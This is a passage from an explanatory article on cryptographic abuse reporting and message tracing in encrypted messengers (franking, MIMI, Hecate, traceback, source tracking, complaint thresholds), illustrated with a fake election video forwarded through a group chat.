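Here "Adv" is an attacker's probability of success. It is at most the combined probability of forging the platform's MAC and of opening one commitment to two different messages, both of which are negligible with HMAC-SHA-256. Carol can still leave messages out, but she cannot hide the omission. These guarantees assume an honest platform, since whoever holds the MAC key can authenticate any order of events.

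A group of *n* people needs 2*n* counters, two for each member. A group of 80 therefore needs 160, and each message produces one acknowledgement of sending and up to 79 of receipt. These extra records could be important in the case of Carol's video if another member had warned the group that it was fake. If the report included the platform's stamp for Bob's receipt of that warning, the moderator could tell whether his phone had accepted it before he posted the video.

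The counters take up little space, but large services prefer servers that keep no record of individual chats, so any server can handle any message. Namavari and Ristenpart offer a variant in which the phones store the counters and return the latest stamped values with each new event. A user could cheat by resubmitting old values, but this would produce two different acknowledgements at the same point in the count, which an honest recipient could report as proof.

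Namavari and Ristenpart leave one form of cheating unsolved. Bob's modified app could display m₁ but never acknowledge it as valid, and then Carol could not report m₁. Her app would detect that the message had arrived without a valid acknowledgement while Bob kept chatting, and it would end the conversation, but she would have no cryptographic proof of what he had done. Namavari and Ristenpart also leave open how to present a causality graph so that ordinary users and moderators can understand it.

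### Franking between providers

So far one company has carried the messages, stamped them and judged the reports. If Bob and Carol use different messengers that can exchange messages, several companies handle each message, and any of them might tamper with the evidence. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a protocol for such exchanges called More Instant Messaging Interoperability (MIMI). *More Instant Messaging Interoperability (MIMI) using HTTPS and MLS* (Barnes, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) includes franking. Version 06 of the draft, dated April 25, 2026, leaves several parts of the design unfinished and expires on October 27, 2026.

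In MIMI, each chat takes place in a "room" hosted by one provider, called the hub. The other participants' providers, called followers, pass messages between the hub and their users. Messages are encrypted end to end with Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an IETF standard. Suppose Bob and Carol use two different followers.

1. Bob's phone puts a random 128-bit number (the salt), his address and the room's address into the message. It computes franking_tag = HMAC-SHA256(salt, message) and attaches the tag to the ciphertext as "additional authenticated data". Servers can read such data, but if anyone changes it, decryption fails.

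2. The hub computes server_frank = HMAC-SHA256(hub_key, franking_tag || context). The context consists of Bob's address, the room's address and the time the hub accepted the message. MLS hides the sender from the hub, so Bob has to supply his address separately.

3. The hub also signs server_frank and the context with a private key. Everyone in the room has the matching public key.

4. The hub sends out the encrypted message, the stamp, the time and the signature, but not Bob's address. Carol's phone finds his address inside the decrypted message and uses it to rebuild the context and check the signature. It also recomputes the franking tag and confirms that the address belongs to the member who sent the message.

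This is mostly Facebook's scheme with different names. One change is that the encryption now ties the franking tag to the ciphertext, so Bob's provider cannot alter the tag unnoticed.

The other change is the hub's signature. Carol cannot check server_frank because only the hub has hub_key, but the signature lets her phone detect a corrupted stamp as soon as the message arrives. Without it, her provider could corrupt the stamp on delivery, and she would find out only when the hub rejected her report. The signature also lets her confirm that Bob gave the hub the same address that appears in the message, without revealing that address to the follower providers.

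A signature that anyone can check appears to do only limited damage to Bob's deniability, because the hub signs the stamp and the context, not the message. An outsider with the public key could confirm that the hub had accepted something from Bob's address in that room at that time, but could not link the signature to any particular words without hub_key. This follows from the formulas. The draft offers no analysis to check it against, since its section on the security of franking still contains only "TBD", though Barnes and colleagues credit Felix Linker with a preliminary formal analysis.

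### The MIMI abuse report

Carol's report goes to the hub, which may be a company with which she has no account. It names the alleged abuser and can include a reason code, a note in her own words and several messages. She can leave out her own identity. Each message comes with its stamp, signature and time of acceptance. The hub verifies the stamp much as Facebook's servers did, and also checks its own signature. It then confirms that it has accepted the report, but doesn't tell her what it will do about it.

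Each message carries a time but no counters, so Carol could still send m₂ and m₃ without m₁, as in the example, and nothing in the evidence would show that m₁ was missing. For video, a MIMI message contains a download address rather than the file itself, so the hub would presumably have to fetch the video while a provider still stored it.

The list of reason codes contains only a reserved zero. Barnes and colleagues judged an existing internet list insufficient and have left themselves a reminder to find a standard set of categories. At present, Carol could not select "spam" or "AI-generated impersonation" and would have to give her reason in the note.

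The format also has an open field, abuse_extensions, where providers could add structured data, such as a flag for suspected AI content or a copy of the file's provenance record. These two uses are inferred from the format, and Barnes and colleagues do not propose them. Franking would not cover anything in this field, because Bob's tag commits him to his message and Carol fills in the field later. Her flag would be only her opinion, while a provenance record would be stronger evidence, but only if it had its own valid signature and matched the reported file.

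### Retracting messages after a report

Even if the hub upholds Carol's report, the other members still have the video on their phones. The hub can already remove Bob from the room or alert its administrators. *More Instance Messaging Interoperability (MIMI)* (Mahy, July 2026), the first version of a separate draft by one of the MIMI authors, proposes that the hub should also be able to ask members' apps to retract messages.

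The hub could list particular messages by their IDs, with an optional reason code, or it could name a sender and retract everything they had posted in the room, either from a stated time or from the beginning. Mahy justifies the broader power with the example of someone impersonating a government health or economy spokesperson. People who believe an impostor or a convincing fake video have no reason to report it, so a system that requires a report on each message will miss most of them.

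The broader power would suit an impostor's account better than Bob's, because using it on Bob's would also remove his harmless messages, replies and reactions. Before retracting anything, each app checks the signature on the request and confirms that the room's rules allow the requester to delete other people's messages. It does not check whether anyone reported the messages or whether they were abusive, so members have to trust the hub's judgement. A modified app could ignore the request. A retraction in the group would not remove Alice's original message to Bob, which is in a different chat, or any copies that members had already forwarded elsewhere.

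## What if the platform does not know the sender, or should not be the judge?

Facebook's stamp relies on the platform seeing who sent each message, and even in MIMI, Bob has to tell the hub his address. Signal tries to avoid learning the sender's name, and some researchers want someone other than the platform to judge reports. Ordinary franking doesn't work in either case, because the platform has to know the sender and check its own stamp.

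### How Signal hides the sender

To deliver a message, Signal's server needs Carol's address but not Bob's. In 2018 Signal released sealed sender, which moves the sender's name inside the encryption. Tyagi, Len and colleagues point out in *Orca* (2022) that this hides only the sender, so the server still learns that Carol received something. The server can also see the internet address the message came from.

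Asecuritysite's *Closing the Gap between Sender Anonymity and Abuse Mitigation* (2022) describes the mechanism. Bob's phone sends Signal his public key and gets back a short-lived, Signal-signed certificate that links the key to him. The phone puts this certificate inside the encrypted message. Carol's phone decrypts the message, checks Signal's signature and shows her that it came from Bob. Since the server can no longer filter messages by sender, Carol's phone also registers a 96-bit access key, which a sender must know to send her a sealed message.

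Suppose Bob sends Carol the sentence "He admits the count is rigged" this way. The server could still stamp his franking tag, but the context would show only that someone wrote to Carol at a certain time. Having Bob's phone put his name inside the commitment along with the sentence would not fix this. *Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) explains that nothing ties the name to the person who wrote the message. Carol could send herself the sentence from a second account with Bob's name in the commitment, and the stamp would be valid. Adding Bob's certificate wouldn't help either, because it authenticates his key and not his words, and Carol has a copy of the certificate from every sealed message he has sent her.

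### A signature that only the moderator can check

Bob would lose his deniability if he used an ordinary signature, because anyone could check it. Tyagi and colleagues start instead from designated-verifier signatures, an idea from 1996, which only one chosen person can check. In their scheme that person is the moderator, who need not be the platform.

The construction uses a fixed public number g in a system where computing g^k is easy but nobody can feasibly recover k from the result. The moderator keeps a secret k and publishes K = g^k. Bob keeps a secret b and publishes g^b. For each message, Bob's phone does the following.

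1. It picks a fresh random number a and computes E = g^a and J = K^a. The moderator can confirm that these belong together by computing E^k, which equals J. To anyone who knows neither a nor k, J looks unrelated to E.

2. It attaches a proof, tied to the exact words of the message, of this statement: "I know b, or I know a number u for which J = g^u." The proof is zero-knowledge, which means that it shows the statement to be true without revealing which half is true.

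If J matches E, a signer who knew u would also need to know k, which only the moderator knows. The moderator can therefore rule out the second half and conclude that the signer knew b, so the message came from Bob.

An outsider can't draw this conclusion, because anyone can forge a signature in Bob's name by picking u, setting J = g^u and choosing E at random. The proof will be valid because its second half is true, and only the moderator can see that J and E don't match.

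But Bob could use the same trick to send Carol a message that the moderator would reject. The scheme therefore needs a further proof for Carol: "J and E belong together, or I know a number w for which R = g^w." Bob's phone builds R from Carol's public key, just as it built J from the moderator's. Carol's phone checks R with her secret key. If the check passes, the second half of the statement is ruled out, so the moderator will accept a report. Otherwise, the phone rejects the message. This provides sender binding, and the moderator's check provides receiver binding.

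Deniability depends on who can forge a signature and whose check the forgery passes. Anyone can forge a signature that looks genuine to the public. Someone with Carol's secret key can forge one that passes her phone's check but fails the moderator's. Someone with the moderator's key can forge one that passes every check. This protects Bob if the moderator's key leaks, because anyone could then have forged a message that seems to carry his signature. Tyagi and colleagues show that some other combinations of properties are impossible. For example, Bob cannot have deniability towards the moderator if the moderator is to hold him accountable.

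The signature takes less than 500 bytes, and their Python program needed less than 10 milliseconds per operation. They tried it on private Twitter messages, with a separate moderation service that used software to score reported messages for toxicity. Lai, Zeng and colleagues later extended the approach to group chats in *Asymmetric Group Message Franking* (2023).

### Hecate's one-time tokens

The proofs take a lot of computation because the moderator takes no part until a report arrives. *Hecate* (Issa, Alhaddad and Varia, 2022) brings the moderator in earlier. Bob's phone logs in to the moderator in advance, perhaps overnight while it is charging, and collects a batch of tokens. Each message uses up one token. Issa's doctoral thesis, *Towards secure computation for people* (2022), includes the Hecate work and gives the steps.

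1. For each token, the moderator encrypts Bob's identity under a key that only the moderator has. The result, x₁, looks random to everyone else. The moderator also makes a one-time signing key pair, then signs x₁, the public half of the pair and the time. Bob receives all this along with the private half.

2. When Bob writes a message m, his phone computes x₂ = H(m) ⊕ x₁, so that x₁ and x₂ together give the hash of the message. It signs x₂ with the one-time key and deletes that key. The token and x₂ travel inside the encryption, and a commitment to x₁ and x₂ travels outside it.

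3. The platform adds the time to the commitment and signs both. It never sees x₁, x₂ or Bob's name.

4. Carol's phone decrypts the message and checks the three signatures, the commitment, and that x₁ ⊕ x₂ = H(m). It also checks that the moderator issued the token shortly before the platform stamped the message. If anything fails, it discards the message.

5. If Carol reports the message, the moderator repeats these checks and decrypts x₁ to find Bob's identity.

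The two times protect Bob if someone breaks into his phone and copies his tokens. Once he regains control, the stolen tokens soon expire, and the moderator won't blame him for anything the thief sends after that. Messages the thief sent during the break-in still count against Bob. Deleting the one-time keys protects earlier messages, because a later thief won't find the keys that signed them. Tyagi and colleagues' scheme relies on long-lived keys and offers neither protection. Hecate also lets a token travel with a forwarded message, and a report then identifies the first sender rather than the forwarder.

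Bob can still deny to outsiders that he sent the message, because they can't read the identity in x₁ and Carol could have signed the same sentence with one of her own tokens. But anyone with a copy of the message can check the public signatures of the moderator and the platform. It follows from the formulas that these signatures, unlike a Facebook stamp, would let Carol prove to a newspaper that some user of the service had sent these words at about this time, though not which user.

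On the same small rented server, Issa measured 0.038 ms for Hecate to prepare a message, against 6.3 ms for Tyagi and colleagues' program. Checking an incoming message took 0.20 ms against 5.5 ms, and checking a report 0.20 ms against 5.9 ms. Hecate had an advantage because it was written in Rust, a much faster language than the Python used for the older program. When Gregoire, Pierce and Eskandarian timed a Rust version of the older scheme in *Onion Franking*, Hecate's lead fell from about 165-fold to 14-fold for preparing a message, and to little more than twofold for the other two steps. Users would not notice the delay from either scheme. In a modified Signal client, Hecate lengthened a message's whole trip from 36.3 to 37.3 ms.

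The moderator takes 0.058 ms to make a token. Issa estimates that computing tokens for 100 billion messages, roughly WhatsApp's daily traffic, would cost 35 cents, but the thesis's own price per batch gives about 35 dollars. A large company could easily afford either. Running a service that every user's phone must contact regularly is harder. If phones fetched tokens just before sending, someone watching the network could link the request to the message, so Issa recommends fetching them well in advance. The public code, Ra1issa's *Hecate* on GitHub, is a prototype with a warning not to deploy it.

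### Networks that also hide who is talking to whom

Sealed sender leaves the recipient visible. Stronger systems pass each message through several servers, run by organisations that users trust not to collude, so that no single server can link Bob to Carol. Tyagi and colleagues' scheme and Hecate both work on such networks. Saba Eskandarian's group at the University of North Carolina found more efficient methods by noticing that one of the servers can usually identify the sender, because Bob's phone has to connect to it first.

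In one family of networks, Bob's phone splits the encrypted message into random-looking shares and gives one to each server. The servers shuffle the shares of many messages before delivering them. Eskandarian (2024), in *Abuse Reporting for Metadata-Hiding Communication Based on Secret Sharing*, makes one of these servers the moderator. The other servers send hashes of their shares to the moderator, which computes a MAC over those hashes, part of its own share, and a context that includes Bob's name. The shuffle changes the shares, so Bob's message includes a short random seed from which Carol's phone can rebuild the original shares for a report. The moderator learns that Bob sent something, but not what or to whom.

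Other networks use onion encryption, in which Bob's phone wraps the message in several layers and each server removes one. Only the first server can identify Bob as the sender, and only the last can identify Carol as the recipient. Gregoire, Pierce and Eskandarian have the first server act as moderator and stamp the commitment as Facebook would. But if the stamp then stayed visible along the route, the first and last servers could match it and link Bob to Carol.

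To prevent this, each server combines the stamp with a different random mask, so the stamp looks new at every step. The masks come from a seed inside Bob's encrypted message, and Carol's phone uses that seed to remove them. Bob might try to escape a report by supplying masks that don't match the seed, which would ruin the stamp. The first server therefore adds a hash of the stamp and its context, and Carol's phone rejects the message if the hash doesn't match after unmasking.

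Carol can send her report through the same network, so the moderator learns what Bob wrote without learning who received it. This matters if she fears retaliation or simply doesn't want the moderator to know that she and Bob talk. It works only because her report leaves out the seed. The committing encryption that Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart defined would have committed Bob to the message and the seed together, and Carol would have had to reveal both. With the seed, a dishonest moderator could recompute the masks, follow the stamp through the network and identify her. Gregoire and colleagues therefore commit to the message separately. (Her words can still give her away if Bob sent them to nobody else.)

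Some networks hide the sender even from the recipient. Carol's report would then reveal the sender to the moderator, even though Carol herself doesn't know who it is. Eskandarian considers this unsuitable for general-purpose messaging, though perhaps acceptable in limited settings.

The table uses measurements that Gregoire and colleagues made on one desktop processor with 100-byte messages. Sizes are the extra bytes for sending, receiving and reporting a message. Times are for preparing a message, checking it on arrival and checking a report. The times in the last two rows assume two servers, and onion franking's sending size also depends on the number of servers.

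| Scheme | Platform learns | Moderator learns | Outsiders can verify | Extra bytes: send, receive, report | Time in ms: send, receive, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook-style franking | Sender, recipient, time | The same, plus any reported message | Nothing | 92, 156, 128 | 0.0009, 0.0008, 0.0004 |
| Asymmetric franking | Nothing beyond what the messenger reveals | Reported message, its sender and recipient | Nothing, since anyone could have forged it | 489, 489, 489 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 |
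| Hecate | Nothing beyond what the messenger reveals | Who collects tokens; reported message and its source | That some user sent it, but not who | 380, 484, 380 | 0.016, 0.10, 0.10, plus 0.029 per token |
| Franking with secret shares | Sender, but not the recipient | The same, plus any reported message | Nothing | 124, 204, 144 | 0.009, 0.009, 0.011 |
| Onion franking, general version | First server: sender. Last server: recipient | Sender and time, plus any reported message | Nothing | 542, 138, 96 | 0.0009, 0.0015, 0.0004, plus 0.12 in advance |

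All of these overheads are small compared with that of sending a photograph or video. Onion franking comes closest to Facebook's speed, but only for a messenger that already runs such a network, and no widely used messenger does. For Signal as it works today, the realistic choices in the table are asymmetric franking and Hecate.

### Several moderators, and who chooses among them

Third-party moderation can also work on a messenger that knows who sent each message. WhatsApp, for example, could keep delivering messages as it does now while an outside body judged reports. Gregoire and colleagues offer a simple scheme for this case in a January 2026 paper. It requires no more work from a user's phone than the franking that WhatsApp and Messenger use. The servers have to do more work, which the paper shows is unavoidable.

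The same paper then allows for several moderators. The platform works with a vetted group of them, and users choose a moderator for the messages they send to friends. One person might prefer a fact-checking organisation and another a charity that works with abuse victims. A sender's choice could be revealing, for instance if the moderator served a religious minority, so the paper treats the privacy of that choice as a separate requirement. It also requires that a message stay deniable towards the platform and every moderator the users didn't choose. The proposed protocols trade privacy against speed in different ways, and in many cases they match or beat earlier schemes that supported only one moderator.

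If senders choose the moderator, Bob might pick whichever one is most lenient towards political fakes. Vetting can exclude a moderator that ignores every report, but honest moderators will still differ over satire or a misleading caption. Letting Carol or the group's administrators limit which moderators they accept would help, though it would give Bob less choice.

Another possibility is to require consensus among a group of moderators. *Committee Moderation on Encrypted Messaging Platforms* (Pattison and Hopper, 2023) modifies Hecate so that nobody can reveal and verify the sender's identity without it. One corrupt or careless moderator then can't expose Bob alone, but decisions take longer, which could matter on the eve of an election.

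### What an expert in AI-made media would gain, and what it would need to be trusted with

Franking can prove that Bob sent the video of the election official, but someone still has to judge whether the video is fake. The WhatsApp reviewers whom ProPublica interviewed had less than a minute per case. An independent body with expertise in AI-made media could examine the file properly, compare it with genuine footage and ask election authorities whether the event took place. If it served several messaging apps, it could also notice when people on all of them were reporting the same clip. It would have less reason than the platform to protect a profitable account or ban a troublesome one.

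An outside moderator would first need to get the video. Because attachments usually travel separately from messages, either the platform would have to release the file or Carol's phone would have to upload its own copy. The moderator would then have to check that copy against the message Bob had committed to, handling keys and duplicates with the care that Facebook's abuse team once lacked.

Such a body would hold considerable power even if it never saw an unreported message. Issa's model protects unreported messages between honest users even when the moderator and the platform collude. But everyone has to take the moderator's word about reported messages, because the same mathematics that lets Bob deny a message to outsiders also stops them from checking the verdict. If the moderator falsely announced that Bob had sent a fake, neither he nor a court could use the cryptography to show that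 the claim was false. A written explanation and a right of appeal would help if the moderator misjudged the video, but not if it lied about who sent it.

Under Hecate, the moderator could also in effect ban people from the messenger without the platform's agreement. Carol's phone rejects any message without a recent token, so if the moderator stopped issuing tokens to Bob, his messages would be rejected. This follows from the design, though the Hecate papers present tokens as a tool for reporting rather than for bans. *Abuse Reporting and Enforcement for Third-Party Moderators in Private Messaging* (Gregoire, Keegan and Eskandarian, 2026) makes enforcement by the moderator an explicit goal. Its scheme gives users credentials that the moderator can revoke without involving the platform. This suits a platform that doesn't want to be responsible for enforcing decisions, or a federation in which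 no provider is clearly responsible. The scheme builds on asymmetric franking and cuts the moderator's work in checking a report sixfold and the data it needs sevenfold.

A dishonest moderator could protect someone as well. In the onion franking paper, Gregoire and colleagues describe how a compromised moderation server could put an invalid stamp on a favoured user's messages. Recipients would not notice until they reported a message and the report failed. In Hecate, the moderator could do this by encrypting nonsense in place of the user's identity, because Carol's phone can check a token's signature but not the contents of x₁. Facebook's franking has the same weakness. Asymmetric franking avoids it because the moderator does nothing until someone reports a message.

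Gregoire and colleagues propose two remedies for franking with stamps. In the first, the server attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it made each stamp correctly. Making the proof takes the server about 0.21 ms per message, and checking it takes the recipient's phone 0.17 ms. The second remedy needs less computation and hides the real commitment among dummies. With two dummies, the server stamps three commitments without knowing which is real, and Carol's phone immediately reports the dummies as a test. A server that spoiled one stamp at random would have a one-in-three chance of picking the real one and escaping detection. It might escape detection once, but probably not if it did this to every message from a favoured politician's account.

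## Can the first sender of a forwarded message be found?

Carol's report proves that Bob posted the fake video to the group, but it reveals nothing about Alice. Only Bob has proof of what she sent him, so a moderator would have to ask him for it. *On the Feasibility of Secure Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (2021) describes Facebook's franking as "a form of traceability". This is true in a limited sense, because a series of reports can lead back from each sender to the one before.

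Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, calls this cooperative tracing in *Thinking about traceability* (2021). He sees no conflict with encryption, because people share only what they were entitled to have. But the trace stops at the first person who refuses to help, has deleted the chat or has lost their phone. If each person had a 90% chance of helping, a trace through ten people would succeed about a third of the time. Researchers have therefore designed schemes in which phones attach tracing information to every message, before anyone complains.

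### Traceback: the whole path or the whole tree

The earliest of these schemes came from Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart (2019), in *Traceback for End-to-End Encrypted Messaging*. The platform keeps a table with a row for each message. Each row contains the key to the previous row, encrypted so that the platform can't read it. Treating Bob's post as a message to Carol alone, it works like this:

1. Alice's phone shares a fresh tracing key k_AB with Bob's. It computes id_AB = F(k_AB, m), where m is the message and F is a keyed function such as HMAC. Alice has no earlier sender to point to, so her phone picks a random key k₀ and computes ct_AB = Enc(k_AB, k₀). The platform stores id_AB and ct_AB, and must also record which accounts they belong to.

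2. When Bob forwards the video, his phone shares a new key k_BC with Carol's. It computes id_BC = F(k_BC, m) and ct_BC = Enc(k_BC, k_AB), and the platform stores these as another row.

3. To report the video, Carol's phone sends the platform m and k_BC. The platform computes F(k_BC, m), finds Bob's row and decrypts k_AB. It then computes F(k_AB, m), finds Alice's row and decrypts k₀. No row matches F(k₀, m), so the chain began with Alice.

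The platform stores the encrypted rows and the users hold the keys, so neither can read the rows alone before someone reports the video. A report lets the platform decrypt only the rows on the chain of forwards that led to that report.

To frame someone, Carol would need a different key and message that produce an id already in the table, which HMAC makes infeasible. Bob could cut the chain by encrypting a random key in place of k_AB, but the trace would then end with him and he would be blamed. *Impact Tracing* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a gap in these protections. The platform stores a row before the recipient's phone has checked it, and keeps the row even if the phone rejects the message as malformed. Malicious users can exploit this mismatch to escape a trace or implicate someone honest. The paper proposes that both sender and recipient submit information about a rejected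 message so that the platform can repeat the check.

This version, called path traceback, exposes everyone on the path from Alice to Carol. Tree traceback adds pointers from each message to its later forwards, so one report exposes everyone who received the video. Tyagi and colleagues suggested that the platform could use this to notify people who had seen or shared a piece of misinformation. If a fake video spread just before an election, notifying those people might do more good than banning Alice.

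Neither version needs much computation. Phones took less than 50 microseconds to make and check the tracing data, and the server took less than 100 microseconds for each message in a trace. Storage is the larger burden, at 36 bytes per message for the path version and 104 for the tree version. At 100 billion messages a day, roughly WhatsApp's traffic, the path version would add 3.6 terabytes daily and the tree version 10.4. The platform doesn't know when users delete their messages, so it has to keep each message's record for as long as it wants the message to be traceable.

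The scheme lets any single recipient start a trace. Tyagi and colleagues suggested requiring several reports, or a moderator's decision on the content, but left the details to future work. Green objected strongly to leaving them for later. In his view, cryptographers have long known how to build access for investigators, and the unsolved scientific problem is how to prevent its misuse.

### Source tracking: only the first sender

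*Secure Complaint-Enabled Source-Tracking for Encrypted Messaging* (Peale, Eskandarian and Boneh, 2021) proposes an alternative that reveals Alice but not the people who forwarded her video. The tracing record travels with the video and is stored on users' phones in a form that only the platform can read, so the scheme needs no table.

1. Alice's phone makes a commitment c to the video, using a random number r. It sends c to the platform, and sends Bob the video, c and r inside the encrypted message.

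2. The platform encrypts Alice's name and, if it wishes, the time under its own secret key. It signs the result together with c and passes this on to Bob. His phone checks the signature and the commitment, then saves them all as a record.

3. When Bob forwards the video, his phone puts Alice's record inside the encrypted message. It sends the platform a commitment to an empty message, which looks like any other commitment. The platform can't tell that this is a forward, so it encrypts and signs Bob's name as usual.

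4. Carol's phone finds that Bob's own commitment is empty. It discards his encrypted name, checks that Alice's record matches the video, and saves that record.

5. If Carol reports the video, her phone sends it to the platform with Alice's record. The platform checks the signature and decrypts Alice's name.

If Bob's app leaves out Alice's record, Carol's phone treats the video as a new message with Bob as its source. Bob can't invent a record naming someone else, because he can't forge the platform's signature. Outsiders can't read the name in a leaked record, so Alice keeps her deniability towards them.

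The difference between traceback and source tracking matters most to people who forwarded the message between its first sender and the person who reported it. Peale and colleagues give the example of a journalist who reports misinformation. Traceback would expose the person who forwarded it to the journalist, but source tracking would not.

In this basic scheme the record never changes, so if Carol receives the same video from two people, she can tell whether both copies descend from the same original message. Peale and colleagues call this *tree-linkable* confidentiality and think it is enough in most situations. An exception is when an insider at the platform sends the same document separately to several people and later learns whose copy got out by seeing which one was reported. Their *tree-unlinkable* scheme prevents this by changing the record's appearance each time the message is forwarded.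 The phone proves in zero knowledge that the new record contains the same name and message as the old one, and the platform authenticates it without seeing either.

The extra privacy costs time and data:

| | No tracking | Tree-linkable | Tree-unlinkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | 0.175 ms | 0.201 ms | 2.7 ms |
| Receiving a forward | 0.116 ms | 0.237 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Server's work per message | none | 0.020 ms | 4.1 ms |
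| Checking a report | none | 0.057 ms | 2.6 ms |
| Extra bytes: send, receive | none | 256, 320 | 712, 1,688 |

Users wouldn't notice any of these delays, but on a platform that processes billions of messages, 4.1 ms of server time for each one is a heavy load, while 0.020 ms is not. Neither scheme stores anything on the server for each message, whereas path traceback would need 3.6 terabytes a day. The time to find Alice stays the same however often people have forwarded her video.

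Both schemes require the platform to know who sends each message, so neither works with Signal's sealed sender. Hecate, the token scheme described in the previous section, can identify the first sender even there. When Bob forwards the video, his phone also sends Alice's token and her value x₂. These still match the video because x₁ and x₂ combine to give its hash no matter who sends it, so a report leads the moderator to Alice.

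Kenney, Tang and Wu (2022) adapted traceback to anonymous messaging in *Anonymous Traceback for End-to-End Encryption*. Their more practical version hides everyone except the original source. They found that it would work with Signal and add less overhead on the phone than sealed sender does.

### Waiting for enough complaints

Under all these designs, a single recipient can reveal the original sender to the platform, even if the two have never met. In *Anonymous Complaint Aggregation for Secure Messaging*, Bell and Eskandarian give the example of a widely forwarded message with the time and place of a protest. Any recipient who disliked the protest could report the message, and the platform would learn who wrote it.

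*Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (Liu, Roche and colleagues, 2021) proposed tracing a message only after many people had complained about it. The researchers reasoned that fake news has to reach many people to do much harm, whereas a leaked document usually goes to a few. Their system, FACTS, attaches an encrypted record of the first sender to each message, much as source tracking does, and adds a way to count complaints without revealing to the server which message they concern.

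FACTS keeps all the complaint counts mixed together in one public table of bits, a variant of a data structure called a Bloom filter. In the tests, a table of 96 million bits (12 megabytes), all starting at 0, was enough for a million complaints a day. If the platform sets the threshold at 1,000 complaints, the video's record determines about 7,400 positions in the table, and each user has a personal list of about 47,300 positions.

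When Carol complains about the video, her phone looks for a 0 at a position assigned to both her and the video. With the paper's settings, they share between three and four positions on average. Her phone asks the server to change one of these shared 0s to a 1. If there are none, it asks the server to change a different bit from her list, so that the request looks the same to the server. The server can check that the bit is on Carol's list, but it can't determine what she complained about.

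Any recipient's phone can then estimate the number of complaints by counting the 1s among the video's positions. Complaints about other messages will have set some of these bits to 1 by chance, about 77 of the 7,400 after a million such complaints. If the count still passes the threshold after allowing for this, the phone sends the video and its record to the server, which decrypts Alice's name.

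The counts were fairly accurate. At a threshold of 1,000, the number of complaints needed was off by at most about 10, and the relative error did not exceed about 3.5% for thresholds between 100 and 1,000. Creating and sending the record for a new message took 98 ms, including 80 ms of simulated network delay.

Complaints are a bottleneck because the server has to lock the whole table while it handles each one. Liu and colleagues calculate that with a round trip of 200 ms, the system could handle only 432,000 complaints a day, less than half the million it was designed for. They suggest using separate tables for different regions. The server also has to clear the table periodically, which would reset the video's count to zero. FACTS works well only with thresholds in the hundreds, so Carol's group of 80 couldn't trigger a trace by themselves if each member complained once.

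In 2024, Bell and Eskandarian published a design with an exact threshold. It splits the work between the platform and an outside moderator, who must not collude. The platform learns who is reporting but not which message they reported. The moderator can count the reports on each message but doesn't know who made them.

It is difficult to stop Carol from reporting the same video repeatedly while keeping her anonymous. Her phone hashes her report to compute a number h, and her account is tied to a secret key u.

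1. Her phone picks a random number r and sends the platform h^r and h^(ru), with a proof that it used her key. The random r hides h from the platform.

2. The platform uses its own secret p to compute h^(rup), authenticates the result with a MAC and returns it.

3. Carol's phone encrypts this for the moderator, together with r, the hash of the report and a copy of the full report that only the platform can open. The platform shuffles a batch of such packages and passes them on.

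4. The moderator removes r, which leaves h^(up). If Carol reports the same video again, the same value will appear and the moderator will discard the duplicate. The value looks random otherwise, so it doesn't identify her.

Once the moderator has received enough different values for one video, it proves this to the platform and hands over the sealed reports. The platform opens one report and uses ordinary source tracking to trace Alice.

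A report takes less than a millisecond of computing on each side and 944 bytes of communication. The moderator's proof is slower because it has to hide the real reports among others. Hiding one report in a batch of 10,000 took 1.42 seconds, so a threshold of 100 would need about two and a half minutes on one processor core. That seems tolerable, since the proof is needed only when a message passes the threshold.

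Thresholds offer less protection than they appear to. Carol's phone has a complete tracing record from the moment the video arrives, so one recipient who cooperates with a dishonest platform can hand it over. Bell and Eskandarian acknowledge this and say their scheme guards against spurious reports by individual users rather than abuse by the platform. Someone with enough fake accounts could also reach the threshold alone.

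Alice could also get around both designs, without any technical skill, by sending the video as a new message to each of 20 groups. The designs count complaints about one original message and its forwards, so each copy would have its own record and count, and complaints from different groups would not be added together. With an AI tool, she could also send every group a different video.

*Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design that tries to deal with the dishonest platform. A trace requires several reports, a match on a regulator's blocklist and approval by a moderator. The regulator, the moderator and the platform must each remove a layer of encryption before anyone can read Alice's name. An innocent message stays untraceable as long as one of them, or the recipients, behaves honestly. But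 someone has to put the video on the blocklist, and who should keep such a list, or who would trust it, is much less clear for political fakes than for CSAM.

### Counting forwards instead

*How to Trace Viral Content in End-to-End Encrypted Messaging* (Branco, Green and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold based on forwarding rather than complaints. Its *hop tracking signatures* let the platform find the originator of a message forwarded through a long chain, while everyone else stays anonymous even if the server is malicious. Green had previously criticised traceback for postponing the problem of misuse.

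The scheme has an anonymity threshold, below which nobody can identify the originator, and a tracing threshold, above which the platform can. Branco and colleagues prove that these thresholds can't be one hop apart if the signatures are *succinct*, meaning that they don't grow as the chain gets longer. A scheme with succinct signatures therefore can't have the ideal cutoff, where a message is, for example, anonymous for its first ten hops and traceable from the eleventh.

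A wider gap makes short signatures possible. For example, the platform might guarantee anonymity up to ten hops and tracing from twenty, with no guarantee in between. The construction uses streaming algorithms, which process long sequences with little memory, and depends on strong cryptographic assumptions. The result is theoretical and far from something a messenger could deploy.

Chain length is also an imperfect measure of harm. Alice's video reached Carol in two hops, so Alice would remain anonymous. If she posted it directly to many large groups, thousands of people could see it without anyone forwarding it.

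### Looking for the people who spread it most

Wang and colleagues argue that forwarding does more to spread misinformation than creating it, and that a small number of people account for most of the spread. Their 2025 scheme, impact tracing, tries to identify those people rather than the first sender, while hiding everyone else's identity.

The scheme uses a chain of keys much like traceback's, but a separate tag server stores the tags showing who sent the message to whom. After a report, the platform works outwards through users' contacts and queries the tag server about each possible forward. The server always returns yes if the forward happened, but it also returns yes for some forwards that didn't happen, for instance 1% of them. These false positives add innocent people to the results as decoys, so appearing there doesn't prove that someone handled the message. The platform then estimates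 how likely each person is to have taken part and names those who score above a cut-off.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 193 days of instant messages among 1,899 members of an online college community. They simulated messages that each reached 773 people on average, and ranked people's influence by how densely connected they were to others who had handled the message. Someone can therefore have many recipients and still rank low. If Bob posted the video to 79 people and none of them passed it on, he would be in the lowest rank.

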